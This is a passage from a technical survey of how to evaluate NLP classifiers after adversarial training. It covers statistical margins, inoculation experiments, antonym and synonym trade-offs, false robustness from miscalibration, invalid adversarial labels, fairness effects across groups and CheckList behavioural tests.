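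The paired interval treats both models as fixed, which is right for a developer deciding whether to release one particular modified model. But a claim that a training method preserves performance also has to cover the models that other training seeds would produce. On the 1,000 HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, the paired standard error can't exceed 3.2 points, however many answers flip, while the difference between two runs of the same BERT training has a standard deviation of about 24 points.

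On MNLI, seeds matter less. Suppose five modified models average 0.2 points below five control models, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The standard error from seeds is 0.4 × √(2/5) = 0.25 points. The standard error from the choice of examples is √(0.0685/9,815), or 0.26 points, at the flip rates Xie and colleagues found for a new seed. The combined standard error is √(0.25² + 0.26²) = 0.36 points, which gives an interval of −0.9 to +0.5 points. The method narrowly passes with a 1-point margin. This calculation slightly overstates the uncertainty, since part of the variation between runs comes from the same chance flips.

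A different seed can also change which of two methods looks better. Singh compared two ways of compressing a model, both of which use a small random sample of text to set the compressed values. In five of eight comparisons, drawing a different sample changed which method scored higher.

### Testing several tasks at once

An evaluator who tests nine tasks for a significant loss at the 5% threshold has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tasks are independent and performance has not changed. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *When Informal Text Breaks NLI* (2026) compares every pair of four models on five datasets. This makes 30 tests, so it uses a threshold of 0.05/30, or about 0.0017.

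If a retention claim requires every task to pass its own non-inferiority test, no correction for multiple comparisons is necessary. A model with an unacceptable loss on any task has at most a 2.5% chance of passing that task, and so of passing overall. However, a model with no unacceptable loss may also fail. With 80% power on each of nine independent tasks, the chance of passing all nine is 0.8⁹, or 13%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about twice as many examples per task.

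Combining the tasks avoids this, but the result depends on how the evaluator combines them. For the three worked cases:

| Method | Change | 95% interval | Retained within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all 41,115 examples | −0.22 | −0.43 to −0.02 | Yes |
| Average the three tasks equally, as GLUE does | −1.39 | −3.3 to +0.6 | Not established |

The pooled result almost entirely reflects QQP, which has 98% of the examples. RTE accounts for most of the change and uncertainty in the equally weighted average. Neither result is a precise estimate of the change on RTE.

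Kübler and colleagues suggest using three tests: one on the pooled flips, one on the task with the strongest evidence of a loss, and one that combines the evidence from all the tasks. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled loss was 0.11 points and not significant (p = 0.21), but the single-task test gave p = 0.014, even after correcting for how the task was chosen. Flagging a model when any of the three tests is significant at the 5% level can raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, so a flag is a reason to look at the task more closely, with new data if possible.

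### Finding the cause of a real loss

Once the evidence shows a real loss, the developer needs to know why it happened. Liu and colleagues designed inoculation by fine-tuning, the experiment that trains a model briefly on a challenge set, to distinguish between possible causes of failure. They describe three outcomes:

- The challenge score rises to near the original score, and the original score holds. The original training data probably lacked this kind of example, and the model could learn it easily.
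- Neither score changes much. The model probably can't learn this kind of input from a small sample.
- The original score falls, whatever happens to the challenge score. Something in the new data conflicts with the old.

They tested two sentence-pair networks from before BERT, ESIM and a decomposable attention model, on five challenge sets made for MNLI. They also tested two reading comprehension models on Jia and Liang's distractor questions. Where the two models tested on a task differ in detail, the table gives the results for only one.

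| Challenge set | What it contains | Challenge score after fine-tuning | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap | Held |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | 100 examples closed over 90% of the gap | Held |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word | Little improvement | Held |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to the premise | Little improvement | Held |
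| Numerical reasoning | Statements about quantities | 100 examples closed the whole gap | Fell substantially |
| Distractor questions | A misleading sentence after the paragraph | 400 examples closed about 60% of the gap | Fell by 7% |

A challenge score that stays flat after fine-tuning is less informative if the model had only a small gap to close. ESIM scored only 2.5% lower on the length set than on ordinary data, so it had little to gain there. Misspellings were a more serious weakness, and fine-tuning barely helped even when Liu and colleagues gave ESIM an extra component that reads words letter by letter.

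They judged that an original score had held without saying how large a drop they would accept, and they trained no control models on ordinary data. The four sets that did no harm partly make up for the missing controls, because if further training alone had damaged the models, the loss should have appeared with those sets too.

The damage from the numerical set probably comes from the three rules about "more than" and "less than" that label 82% of its 7,596 pairs correctly:

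1. If neither sentence contains either phrase, answer "contradiction". This is right for all 1,235 such pairs.
2. If the hypothesis contains one, answer "neutral". This is right for 2,532 of 2,664 pairs.
3. If only the premise contains one, answer "entailment". This is right for 2,466 of 3,697 pairs.

Most MNLI pairs contain neither phrase, so a model that strictly followed the first rule would label nearly all of them contradictions, although only about a third are. The fine-tuned models can't have followed it that strictly, or their original scores would have collapsed, but even a weak tendency to label pairs as contradictions would cause the kind of loss that Liu and colleagues saw.

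A lopsided set of labels can cause the same damage. Another challenge set, built from antonyms, has "contradiction" as the correct answer for every pair. A model that always gives that answer would score perfectly on this set but fail on most ordinary pairs. Liu and colleagues left the set out of their main comparison because they would learn little about the model from the result.

Two checks help separate the causes of a drop in original performance. The developer can first repeat the training with original examples mixed in. If the drop disappears, the model had probably been forgetting the old task. If it remains, the developer can look for simple rules that fit the adversarial examples, such as a phrase or sentence position that predicts the label, and count how often each rule fails on ordinary data.

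### The question-answering follow-up

*Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* tried to reduce the loss of accuracy on ordinary questions by choosing the training examples more carefully. It used a small ELECTRA model and a version of the distractor test with 1,787 questions, 728 of which had a potentially misleading distractor. Before training on the chosen examples, the model correctly answered 45.3% of those 728 questions and 74.7% of the rest.

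The new method trains the model on the challenge set for five passes and records how much its F1 on each question varies between passes. It then fine-tunes the original model only on the questions whose scores varied most, on the theory that the model learns most from these ambiguous cases. The table gives F1 for this method and two alternatives. In the shuffled test, the paragraph's sentences, including the distractor, are in random order. TriviaQA is a separate set of trivia questions.

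| Fine-tuning examples | SQuAD | Distractor last | Sentences shuffled | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.32 | 71.02 | 69.05 | 49.84 |
| 700 chosen at random | 84.24 | 81.33 | 73.93 | 48.00 |
| 700 with distractors | 83.32 | 82.13 | 75.73 | 45.35 |
| 500 most ambiguous | 83.61 | 83.38 | 76.03 | 46.90 |

The paper concludes that the new method repairs more and damages ordinary performance less. The scores support the claim about repair, but the model trained on ambiguous examples lost more ordinary performance than the one trained on randomly selected examples. It dropped 2.7 points on SQuAD, compared with 2.1, and 2.9 on TriviaQA, compared with 1.8.

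Chance can't easily explain the losses on SQuAD. Its development set has 10,570 questions, and the share of exactly correct answers fell by 2.15 points with random selection. Even if a fifth of the answers had switched between right and wrong, the confidence interval for the change would be about −3.0 to −1.3 points, so even its smallest loss would exceed a 1-point margin. Random and ambiguous selection differ by 0.6 points on the same measure, which chance could explain, so the evidence doesn't show that either method preserves more performance on SQuAD.

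The shuffled test was meant to check whether the model had merely learned to ignore the last sentence. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 2.0 points lower on shuffled paragraphs than on the ordinary distractor test. Afterward, the difference was 7.4 points with both random and ambiguous selection, so much of the improvement seems to depend on the distractor's position. The fine-tuning examples also came from the challenge set, and the paper describes no held-out part, so some of the improvement may come from memorized answers.

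### Choosing the margin and accepting a loss

A margin should reflect how much a loss in performance would harm the people who use the model. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of models that choose between actions, set a 2-point margin before collecting its data. The US Food and Drug Administration also requires drug trials to set their margins in advance. The study chose 2 points because its 2,000 test items could not reliably detect a much smaller loss, and it advises a smaller margin where a wrong action has serious consequences. Its margin is honest about what the test can measure, but doesn't show that users can tolerate a 2-point loss. If they can't, the test set should be larger so that it can detect smaller losses.

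A margin chosen after the results are known can always be made wide enough for a model to pass. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of changes to the internal signals of models that use software tools, a reviewer suggested a margin of 7 points after the main results were known. All five comparisons fell within it, and the paper labels the finding exploratory. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, uses a margin of 10 points to call a model's performance in the two languages equivalent, although four models showed detectable differences of up to 4.8 points. A 10-point margin may suit a comparison of puzzle difficulty, but it would be far too loose for checking whether a model kept its original performance.

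The margin should also be small compared with the model's original advantage over guessing. BERT gets about 67% on RTE, where guessing gets about 50%. With a 5-point margin, training could remove nearly a third of that advantage and the performance would still count as kept. On a task where the model scores 95%, a 5-point drop would double its errors.

Whether to accept a known loss depends on what the repair gains and how often attacks occur. In Jia and Liang's experiment, BiDAF lost 0.7 points on original questions and gained 35.6 on AddSent. If all errors cost the same, the repair pays off when

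share of attacks × 35.6 > share of ordinary questions × 0.7

or when more than about 1.9% of questions come with an AddSent distractor. If an error under attack costs ten times as much, about 0.2% is enough. But against AddSentMod, the slightly altered attack, the gain was only 4.9 points, and at equal costs at least 12.5% of questions would have to be attacks. A cautious developer would repeat the calculation with the lower end of the interval for the loss.

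This calculation counts all ordinary errors equally. A clinic might accept a few more errors on routine questions but none on questions about drug doses. Each important group of inputs therefore needs its own margin and enough test examples to check that margin.

If a developer repairs a model every month by retraining it and compares each new version only with the previous one, five losses of 0.8 points could each fall within a 1-point margin but add up to 4 points. The developer can catch this by comparing every new version with the first model, on test data that wasn't used to choose between versions.

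## Failures that adversarial training can introduce

A margin on the original test set limits only the errors a model makes on ordinary inputs. Adversarial training can also change how a model handles inputs that are rare in that set, and it can distort confidence scores, which accuracy does not measure. Researchers have studied several of these effects closely enough that an evaluator can test for each one directly.

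### Ignoring changes of meaning

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of adversarial example. In a fickle example, a small edit, such as replacing a word with a synonym, changes the model's answer even though the correct answer stays the same. In an obstinate example, a small edit, such as replacing a word with its opposite, changes the correct answer but the model's answer stays the same.

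In one example, BERT correctly labelled the Quora questions "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" as duplicates. After "digital" was changed to "digitized", BERT labelled them as different, which is a fickle error. After "difference" was changed to "sameness", BERT still labelled them as duplicates, with 97.6% confidence, which is an obstinate error.

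Training on synonym swaps targets only fickle errors, where a model changes its answer even though the correct label stays the same. The model sees altered sentences with their original labels, so training rewards it for keeping its answer. These methods measure the size of an edit by the distance between word vectors, which is often small for opposites such as "good" and "bad". Swapping six words for synonyms can therefore move a sentence further than swapping one word for its antonym. A model that has learned to keep its answer after the synonym swaps may also keep it after the antonym swap, even when the correct label has changed.

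Chen and colleagues tested this with a training method called SAFER, which replaces random words in each training sentence with near-synonyms and keeps the label. SAFER has the same purpose as adversarial training, but its examples are not strictly adversarial because it doesn't search for replacements that fool the model. They trained BERT and RoBERTa this way for 15 passes through the data, then ran a synonym attack that could change any number of words and an antonym attack that could change only one. The antonym attack succeeded if the model's answer stayed the same. They left out MNLI's "neutral" pairs and QQP's non-duplicates because an antonym is unlikely to change the correct answer for those.

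The table gives results in percent. The balanced method is the paper's own remedy. The A2T figures have no stated spread and appear to come from single runs, while the others are averages over three runs.

| Task and model | Training | Accuracy | Synonym attack success | Antonym attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | Ordinary | 84.01 | 36.63 | 57.48 |
| | A2T | 84.44 | 21.67 | 56.51 |
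| | SAFER | 83.81 | 10.61 | 63.33 |
| | Balanced | 84.66 | 25.70 | 34.25 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | Ordinary | 87.74 | 30.86 | 55.86 |
| | A2T | 86.98 | 19.78 | 56.84 |
| | SAFER | 86.18 | 10.00 | 67.15 |
| | Balanced | 87.44 | 27.54 | 33.02 |
| QQP, BERT | Ordinary | 90.78 | 21.16 | 44.94 |
| | A2T | 90.70 | 14.71 | 36.27 |
| | SAFER | 90.85 | 4.83 | 50.10 |
| | Balanced | 90.82 | 15.73 | 16.24 |

SAFER made BERT much more resistant to synonym swaps on MNLI, but the antonym attack's success rate rose by nearly 6 points. The standard error of that difference is about 0.9 points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, even with three runs. For RoBERTa, the rate rose by 11 points.

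BERT's results on the original test set showed no sign of the failure. Its accuracy on MNLI fell by 0.2 points, less than the typical variation between runs, and its accuracy on QQP rose slightly. RoBERTa lost 1.6 points on MNLI, enough to fail a 1-point margin, but an evaluator could not have told from that loss that the model was overlooking antonyms.

Most of these obstinate errors already occurred in ordinary BERT, which kept its answer after the antonym swap in more than half of the MNLI pairs it had first answered correctly. SAFER made this weakness worse. An evaluator could count the new failures by listing the pairs where the original model changed its answer after the swap and the modified model didn't.

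The effect also depends on the training method. A2T, which trains on synonym swaps that fooled the model, kept the antonym rate on MNLI within a point of ordinary training for both models. On QQP, the rate fell by almost 9 points for BERT and rose by 2 for RoBERTa. A2T adds a limited number of altered sentences, whereas SAFER alters sentences throughout training. A2T also gave less protection against synonyms than SAFER did. Vulnerability to antonyms may therefore grow with the strength of the training. Consistent with this, SAFER gave more resistance to synonyms and less to antonyms when the batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update) was smaller.

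The type of edit also matters. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, they found the same trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. They also tested toxic comment classification, where adding toxic words fooled the models almost 100% of the time. Because that failure rate could hardly rise, the test couldn't reveal a trade-off.

#### Antonyms that leave the answer unchanged

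Some antonym swaps don't change the correct answer. Suppose a premise recommends going out because the weather is great, and the hypothesis recommends outdoor activities. Changing "great" to "bad" makes the premise odd, but it still recommends going out. The model is right to keep its answer, yet this counts as a successful attack.

Chen and colleagues found that antonym swaps changed the meaning most of the time, but they don't report how often the swaps left it unchanged. These faulty swaps affect the comparison between models as well as the absolute numbers. If SAFER teaches a model to ignore irrelevant changes, the model will correctly keep its answer on more of the faulty swaps, and its antonym attack success rate will rise. Part of the 6-point increase could therefore be an improvement. An evaluator can settle this by asking people to label the swapped pairs on which the two models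 differ, without telling them which model gave which answer.

#### Training on both kinds of edit

The balanced method gives the model a synonym version s and an antonym version a of each training sentence x. It adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss, multiplied by a weight:

penalty = max(0, d(x, s) + m − d(x, a))

Here d is the distance between two sentences in the model's internal representation, and m is a margin. With m = 1, a synonym version at distance 0.1 and an antonym version at distance 0.3 give a penalty of 0.8. Moving the antonym version out to 0.9 lowers the penalty to 0.2. Training therefore pulls synonym versions closer and pushes antonym versions away.

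For BERT on MNLI, the antonym attack's success rate fell from 57.5% to 34.3%, and accuracy held steady. The method reduced the success of synonym attacks by only about two fifths as much as SAFER did. The antonyms in training and testing came from the same source, so the results don't show whether the model would notice other changes of meaning, such as a different date or quantity.

#### Larger models

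Large chat models also overlook changes in meaning. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, edited programming problems, gave them to six leading models of the time, and ran the resulting code on the tests for the unedited problems. If an edit changes the task, code that still passes the old tests suggests that the model ignored the edit. This happened often across 11,853 generated answers. Even when 90% of the prompt's text was removed, the code passed in 85% of cases, so the models may have been recalling familiar solutions. The study didn't compare models before and after adversarial training, so it can't link the weakness to such training.

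*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compares three categories of training meant to make a large model's performance depend less on how someone phrases a prompt. Such training could have the same side effect as SAFER, but no one seems to have tested a large model before and after it, as was done with BERT.

### Distorted confidence and false robustness

Many attacks rely on the model's confidence scores. TextFooler, for example, uses them to find the words that most affect the model's prediction. If the scores barely change, this search may fail even though a successful rewording exists.

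A classifier first gives each class c a raw score l, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(l_i / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a film review gets a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", and swapping one word lowers the first logit to 1. At T = 1, confidence in "positive" falls from 88.1% to 73.1%, so the attack can detect that the swap helped. At T = 0.1, it falls from 99.9999998% to 99.995%, a change easily lost in noise or rounding. The model answers "positive" in all four cases, because dividing both logits by T doesn't change which is larger.

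In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made a model look robust without changing any of its answers. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on short film reviews, then lowered its temperature. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. When they ran the attack on a copy of the model with a sensible temperature, it found the adversarial examples it had missed, and accuracy returned to 17.8%.

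Some adversarial training methods cause the same distortion by accident. One is DDi-AT, which Raina and colleagues adapted from image recognition. The table gives results in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary reviews | Mean confidence, ordinary reviews | Accuracy under TextFooler | The same, after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.96 | 97.08 | 17.82 | |
| The same model, lower temperature | 88.96 | 99.98 | 54.35 | 17.82 |
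| Ordinary training with gradient normalization | 88.56 | 99.96 | 47.22 | 18.79 |
| PGD | 88.24 | 97.56 | 19.92 | |
| PGD with gradient normalization | 88.59 | 99.96 | 58.02 | 17.73 |
| DDi-AT | 87.90 | 99.97 | 56.54 | 18.36 |

DDi-AT appeared to triple the model's accuracy under attack, but calibration removed nearly all of the gain. Gradient normalization, which rescales every training update to the same length, caused the false gain. Updates normally shrink as the model becomes confident of the right answers, but rescaling keeps them large, which probably explains why confidence continues to climb. Ordinary training with the same step also produced much of the false gain (third row), so adversarial examples are not needed to cause it.

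Accuracy on the original test set hardly changed for any of these models, but mean confidence on the same reviews reveals the problem. The DDi-AT model was right 88% of the time, yet almost 100% confident on average. Ordinary training also produced an overconfident model, but its mean confidence fell to 86.0% on altered reviews, while the DDi-AT model's stayed at 99.9%. This distortion is a new failure because a company that sends uncertain cases to a human reviewer could no longer rely on low confidence to flag altered reviews.

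The check for false robustness has three steps:

1. On labelled examples that were not used for training, find the temperature that gives the correct answers the highest probability overall. Statisticians call this minimizing the negative log-likelihood.
2. Divide the model's logits by this temperature and run the attack on the adjusted copy.
3. Give the adversarial examples it finds to the unadjusted model and count the errors.

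If accuracy is much lower than under a direct attack, the model appeared robust mostly because the direct attack's search failed. The same evaluation should include the original model, since it may also be poorly calibrated.

Step 1 can fail for underconfident models, whose probabilities are all close to chance. Raina and colleagues made a model underconfident by raising its temperature. Its accuracy under DeepWordBug, an attack that alters characters, rose from 20.1% to 32.2%, and ordinary calibration lowered it only to 31.5%. Choosing the temperature that made the attack most effective on separate examples lowered it to 22.0%, but this takes longer because it requires running the attack at many temperatures. Reusing examples that fooled another model is only a partial substitute, since it left the DDi-AT model with some of its false robustness.

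Plain adversarial augmentation did not have this problem. Adding DeepWordBug's examples to the training data raised accuracy from 20.1% to 37.4% under DeepWordBug and from 17.8% to 22.4% under TextFooler, and Raina and colleagues report the same scores after calibration. These gains are much smaller than the false ones, and accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by 1.8 points. Raising the temperature during training, instead of changing it afterwards, also gave a real improvement. With a training temperature of 200, the third-row model's calibrated accuracy under TextFooler rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by 1 point.

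All of these results come from BERT-like classifiers, and Raina and colleagues leave large generative models to future work. The check is also relevant to the SAFER results, because the synonym attack there ranks words by importance too. Part of the fall from 36.6% to 10.6% could therefore reflect a harder search, and running the attack on calibrated models would show whether it does.

### Adversarial examples with the wrong label

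Automatic edits can also leave a text with the wrong label. In one review, TextFooler changed "always watchable yet hardly memorable" to "always watchable yet just memorable". The original label was negative, and BERT labelled the new version positive. A person could well label it positive too, but adversarial augmentation would add it to the training data as a negative review.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, set out four constraints that such edits may need to meet, depending on their purpose:

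- The text keeps its meaning.
- The edit adds no grammatical errors.
- The new text shares most of its characters with the old.
- A reader would not suspect that anyone had changed it.

Preserving the meaning of the text matters most for augmentation, but it doesn't always preserve the label. For example, if the task is to distinguish modern English from the English of Shakespeare's time, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

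People rated how much they agreed that the edits preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and those of GeneticAttack, another synonym attack, averaged 2.70, both below the 4 that meant "agree". Earlier studies had reported better results, but many of them asked how similar the two texts were. Two sentences that differ by one word look similar even when that word reverses the meaning. For half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker also found more errors in the edited text than in the original.

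Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. They raised the minimum similarity between the vectors of a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of at least 0.98 between the whole texts, and added the grammar checker. On short film reviews, the average rating for preserving meaning rose from 3.37 to 4.18, while the attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. Much of the original attack's apparent success had come from edits that these rules exclude.

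Training on examples from the two attacks also had different effects. From 9,595 reviews, the loose version produced 7,382 adversarial examples and the strict version only 825. Morris and colleagues added each set to the original data and fine-tuned BERT with five random seeds. The loose examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, and the strict ones slightly raised it. Because the loose set was nine times as large, the quality of the examples may not explain the whole difference. A random sample of 825 examples from the loose set would have made a fairer comparison.

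Neither set made the models significantly more robust. Jin and colleagues had reported a gain from training on TextFooler's examples, but Morris and colleagues found large variation between seeds and even between passes through the data. They suggest the earlier gain may have come from one lucky run.

Other automatic attacks also often produce invalid labels, as the crowdworkers' rejections for Adversarial GLUE suggest. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) ran five attacks on 19 models and asked GPT-4 for the correct label of each altered text. On MNLI, three of the attacks changed the correct label in about 40% of cases, and a fourth did so even more often. On AGNews, a dataset of news articles labeled by topic, the attacks changed it in 11% to 32% of cases.

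These rates are approximate because Gupta and colleagues used 100 examples per task and estimated that GPT-4 mislabelled 10% to 20% of them. If GPT-4 was equally likely to mislabel either kind of example, an observed rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 33% to 38%. GPT-4's errors could account for almost all of the lowest rate on AGNews.

Even if only a third of the altered examples had wrong labels, a developer who added enough of them to equal 20% of MNLI's training set, or about 78,600, would add around 26,000 mislabeled examples. These would make up only 5.6% of the enlarged training set, but they would all involve the kind of edit that the training is meant to address.

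The original test set may barely show this damage. The loss was clear with A2T-MLM but small in the experiment with loose and strict examples. The fault is easier to find before training, by having people label a random sample of the new examples without seeing the intended answers. If 60 of 200 intended answers are wrong, the 95% interval for the error rate is roughly 24% to 36%, which is precise enough to reject the data.

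### How to count a successful attack

Invalid examples also distort the test after training. The usual attack success rate is the share of correctly answered inputs for which the attack finds an edit that changes the model's answer. If the edit also changes the correct answer, the model may be right to change its answer, but the change still counts as a successful attack.

When an attack's edits change the correct answer but the old labels are kept, a before-and-after comparison can count new errors as improvements. Suppose an attack edits 100 inputs that the original model gets right, and the model's answer changes on 90. On 36 of those 90, the edit has changed the correct answer, and the model's new answer is right. Adversarial augmentation then adds similar examples with their old labels, and the modified model learns to keep its old answer on 30 of the 36. If nothing else changes, the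 attack success rate falls from 90% to 60%, although the training has fixed no errors and has introduced 30. These are obstinate errors, in which the model keeps its old answer after the correct answer has changed, so testing on edits that do change the correct answer would expose them.

Gupta and colleagues propose a stricter count, in which an attack succeeds only if all three of these hold:

- The model's answer to the edited text differs from the original label.
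- The original label is still correct for the edited text.
- A separate program for detecting attacks accepts the edited text as genuine.

TextFooler's success rate on MNLI against GPT2-XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, fell from 94.9% under the old definition to 6% under the new one. The detector was a BERT model trained on TextFooler's own examples, so it was especially good at catching them, and the drop doesn't mean that 89% of the attacks were invalid. For DeepWordBug, an attack the detector had not been trained on, the new definition lowered the success rate by 51.5 points on MNLI and 20.3 points on AGNews.

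A detector can make any attack fail by rejecting every input, so Gupta and colleagues also report that the detector rejected 6.6% of genuine MNLI examples and 0.8% of genuine AGNews examples. A developer who used it to filter inputs to an MNLI model would have to count those rejections as lost performance.

An evaluator of adversarial augmentation should assess each requirement separately. The model has made an error only if the label is still correct after the edit. The detector is a separate program that would protect the original model too. In the example above, the evaluator would first remove the 36 invalid edits, leaving 54 real successes against the original model. If a detector caught 45 of these, 9 would remain. Reporting 90, 54 and 9 shows how much each requirement contributes. The evaluator should compare the second count, valid successes before detection, before and after training.

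### Uneven effects across groups of people

A classifier can keep the same overall accuracy after training while its errors shift from one group of people to another. A common example is a toxic comment filter that learns to treat words such as "gay" as signs of abuse and so removes harmless comments about gay people. Training on word swaps might make this better or worse, depending on which words the model learns to ignore.

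In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested this with a standard called equalized odds. A toxicity filter meets the standard if its true positive rate (the share of toxic comments it catches) and its false positive rate (the share of harmless comments it flags) are the same for every group. To measure how far a filter falls short, they add up the absolute differences between each group's rate and the overall rate.

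Suppose the filter wrongly flags 5% of all harmless comments, but 7% of those that mention women, 4% of those that mention men and 15% of those that mention gay people. The gap in false positives is the sum of the differences from the overall rate, 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.13. The total gap is this figure plus the gap in true positives.

They used two tasks: Jigsaw, a large set of online comments labelled for toxicity, and Bias in Bios, where the model guesses a person's occupation from a biography. On Bias in Bios, they measured only the gap in true positives between men and women. They trained BERT with SAFER and a small convolutional network with interval bound propagation (IBP), which calculates an upper limit on the model's loss over all allowed word swaps and trains the model to lower that limit. Some versions also included swaps between words such as "he" and "she".

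| Task and model | Training | Task score | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw, small network | Ordinary | 0.957 | 0.508 |
| | IBP | 0.913 | 0.184 |
| | IBP with gender swaps | 0.947 | 0.237 |
| Jigsaw, BERT | Ordinary | 0.914 | 0.553 |
| | SAFER | 0.918 | 0.286 |
| | SAFER with gender swaps | 0.968 | 0.347 |
| Bias in Bios, small network | Ordinary | 0.787 | 0.131 |
| | IBP | 0.743 | 0.127 |
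| | IBP with gender swaps | 0.749 | 0.104 |
| Bias in Bios, BERT | Ordinary | 0.796 | 0.148 |
| | SAFER | 0.744 | 0.134 |
| | SAFER with gender swaps | 0.761 | 0.097 |

Here the side effect was beneficial, as SAFER nearly halved the gap on Jigsaw. BERT's overall score barely changed, so the original test score would not have shown the improvement, and it can fail to show damage in the same way. On Bias in Bios, the gap shrank by only 0.014 while the task score fell by 0.052. The tables don't include variation between runs, so it's hard to know whether such a small reduction would recur.

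A smaller gap between groups can also come from a worse model. Pruksachatkun and colleagues point out that a model that catches no true positives in any group has a true positive gap of zero. Similarly, a filter that rarely flags anything has a small false positive gap because it flags few harmless comments in any group. IBP lowered the small network's false positive gap from 0.197 to 0.005, but the network's overall score also fell. The rates for each group would show whether the network became fairer or just flagged fewer comments.

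The models probably improved because they relied less on gendered words. Pruksachatkun and colleagues used LIME, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to an answer, on 182 Jigsaw comments. They counted the gendered words among the five most important words in each comment, and the total fell from 69 for ordinary BERT to 37 for the SAFER model. The drop may be smaller in the full dataset, because they selected comments that ordinary BERT wrongly classified as toxic and the SAFER model classified correctly.

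The gender swaps show that a fix for some groups can fail to help others. They reduced the gap on Bias in Bios, but on Jigsaw they left a larger gap than SAFER or IBP alone. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suggest this is because the swaps covered only male and female words, whereas the Jigsaw comments also mention non-binary people and sexual orientation.

Retraining on examples of unfair treatment improves fairness more directly. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) describes a search for inputs where changing a protected attribute changes the model's output. Retraining on these inputs improved fairness on text datasets by an average of 60.2%, about the same as the 61.0% from a certified method related to IBP. A large gain is less surprising here than SAFER's, which came from a general list of synonyms, because this retraining targeted the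 same property that was measured.

Evidence from images is less encouraging. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), adversarial training raised the error rate much more for pictures of dogs and cats than for pictures of cars and ships. It also reduced errors under attack by less for dogs and cats. The paper's hypothesis is that such training makes hard classes harder. The study compared image classes, but a language model could show the same pattern across groups of people if one group's dialect or usual topics were already difficult for it.

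Results differ by method and task, so an evaluator needs to measure both error rates for each group in the original, control and modified models. An overall rate can hide a large change in a small group.

The test set also needs extra examples about small groups. With 200 harmless comments about a group and a false positive rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 14%, which is too wide to detect a modest change. Detecting a small loss may take more than 200 comments, even in a paired comparison of the two models.

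## Searching for failures nobody predicted

The checks for antonyms, confidence and group differences cover failures that researchers have already described. Adversarial training can also cause errors that nobody has thought to test for. To find them, an evaluator can write broad sets of tests, use a language model to help search for failures, or have a language model describe how the two models' answers differ.

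### Behavioural test suites

A behavioural test is a small set of inputs with a stated expectation about the model's output. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, which arranges such tests in a grid. Each row is an ability, such as handling negation, typos or the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known labels. A sentiment classifier should call "I didn't love the food" negative.
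- An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer. Changing "Cuba" to "Canada" in a tweet to an airline shouldn't change its predicted sentiment.
- A directional test makes a change that should push the answer one way. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its predicted sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests work on unlabelled text because they only compare the model's answers before and after a change to the text. Templates can generate many test sentences from a few words, as when "I [negation] [verb] the [noun]" produces 1,000 sentences from 5 negations, 10 verbs and 20 nouns.

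Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on BERT and RoBERTa models trained on QQP, GLUE's task of spotting duplicate questions. The models' accuracies were almost the same, at 91.1% and 91.3%, but they failed different tests:

| Question pair | Duplicates? | BERT failures | RoBERTa failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating "after 10pm" / "before 10pm" | No | 98.0% | 34.4% |
| Life "before becoming" / "after becoming" an agent | No | 100.0% | 0.0% |
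| "a biased person" / "a person who is not biased" | No | 18.6% | 0.0% |
| "more optimistic" / "less pessimistic" | Yes | 69.4% | 100.0% |
| "Does Anna love Benjamin?" / "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" | Yes | 65.8% | 98.6% |

Ordinary test data can hide such failures even when it contains the feature in question. BERT scored 91.5% on film reviews containing a negation, probably because most reviews offer other clues to the writer's opinion. But it failed on 74.0% of test sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great."

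To compare models before and after adversarial augmentation, the evaluator runs the same test suite on the original, control and modified models and looks for tests where only the modified model's failure rate has risen. Xie and colleagues sorted regressions this way. The evaluator first needs to check the suite's expected answers. For example, Luz de Araujo and Roth found that the released suite labels "Is Rachel faithful to Christian?" and "Is Christian faithful to Rachel?" as duplicates, which they took to be a mistake and corrected.

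The grid also leads people to test things they would otherwise skip. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, 18 people spent two hours testing BERT on QQP. On average, those with no guidance covered 3.2 abilities and found 2.2 serious bugs, while those given the list of abilities and the template tools covered 7.8 and found 6.2.

### Contrast sets

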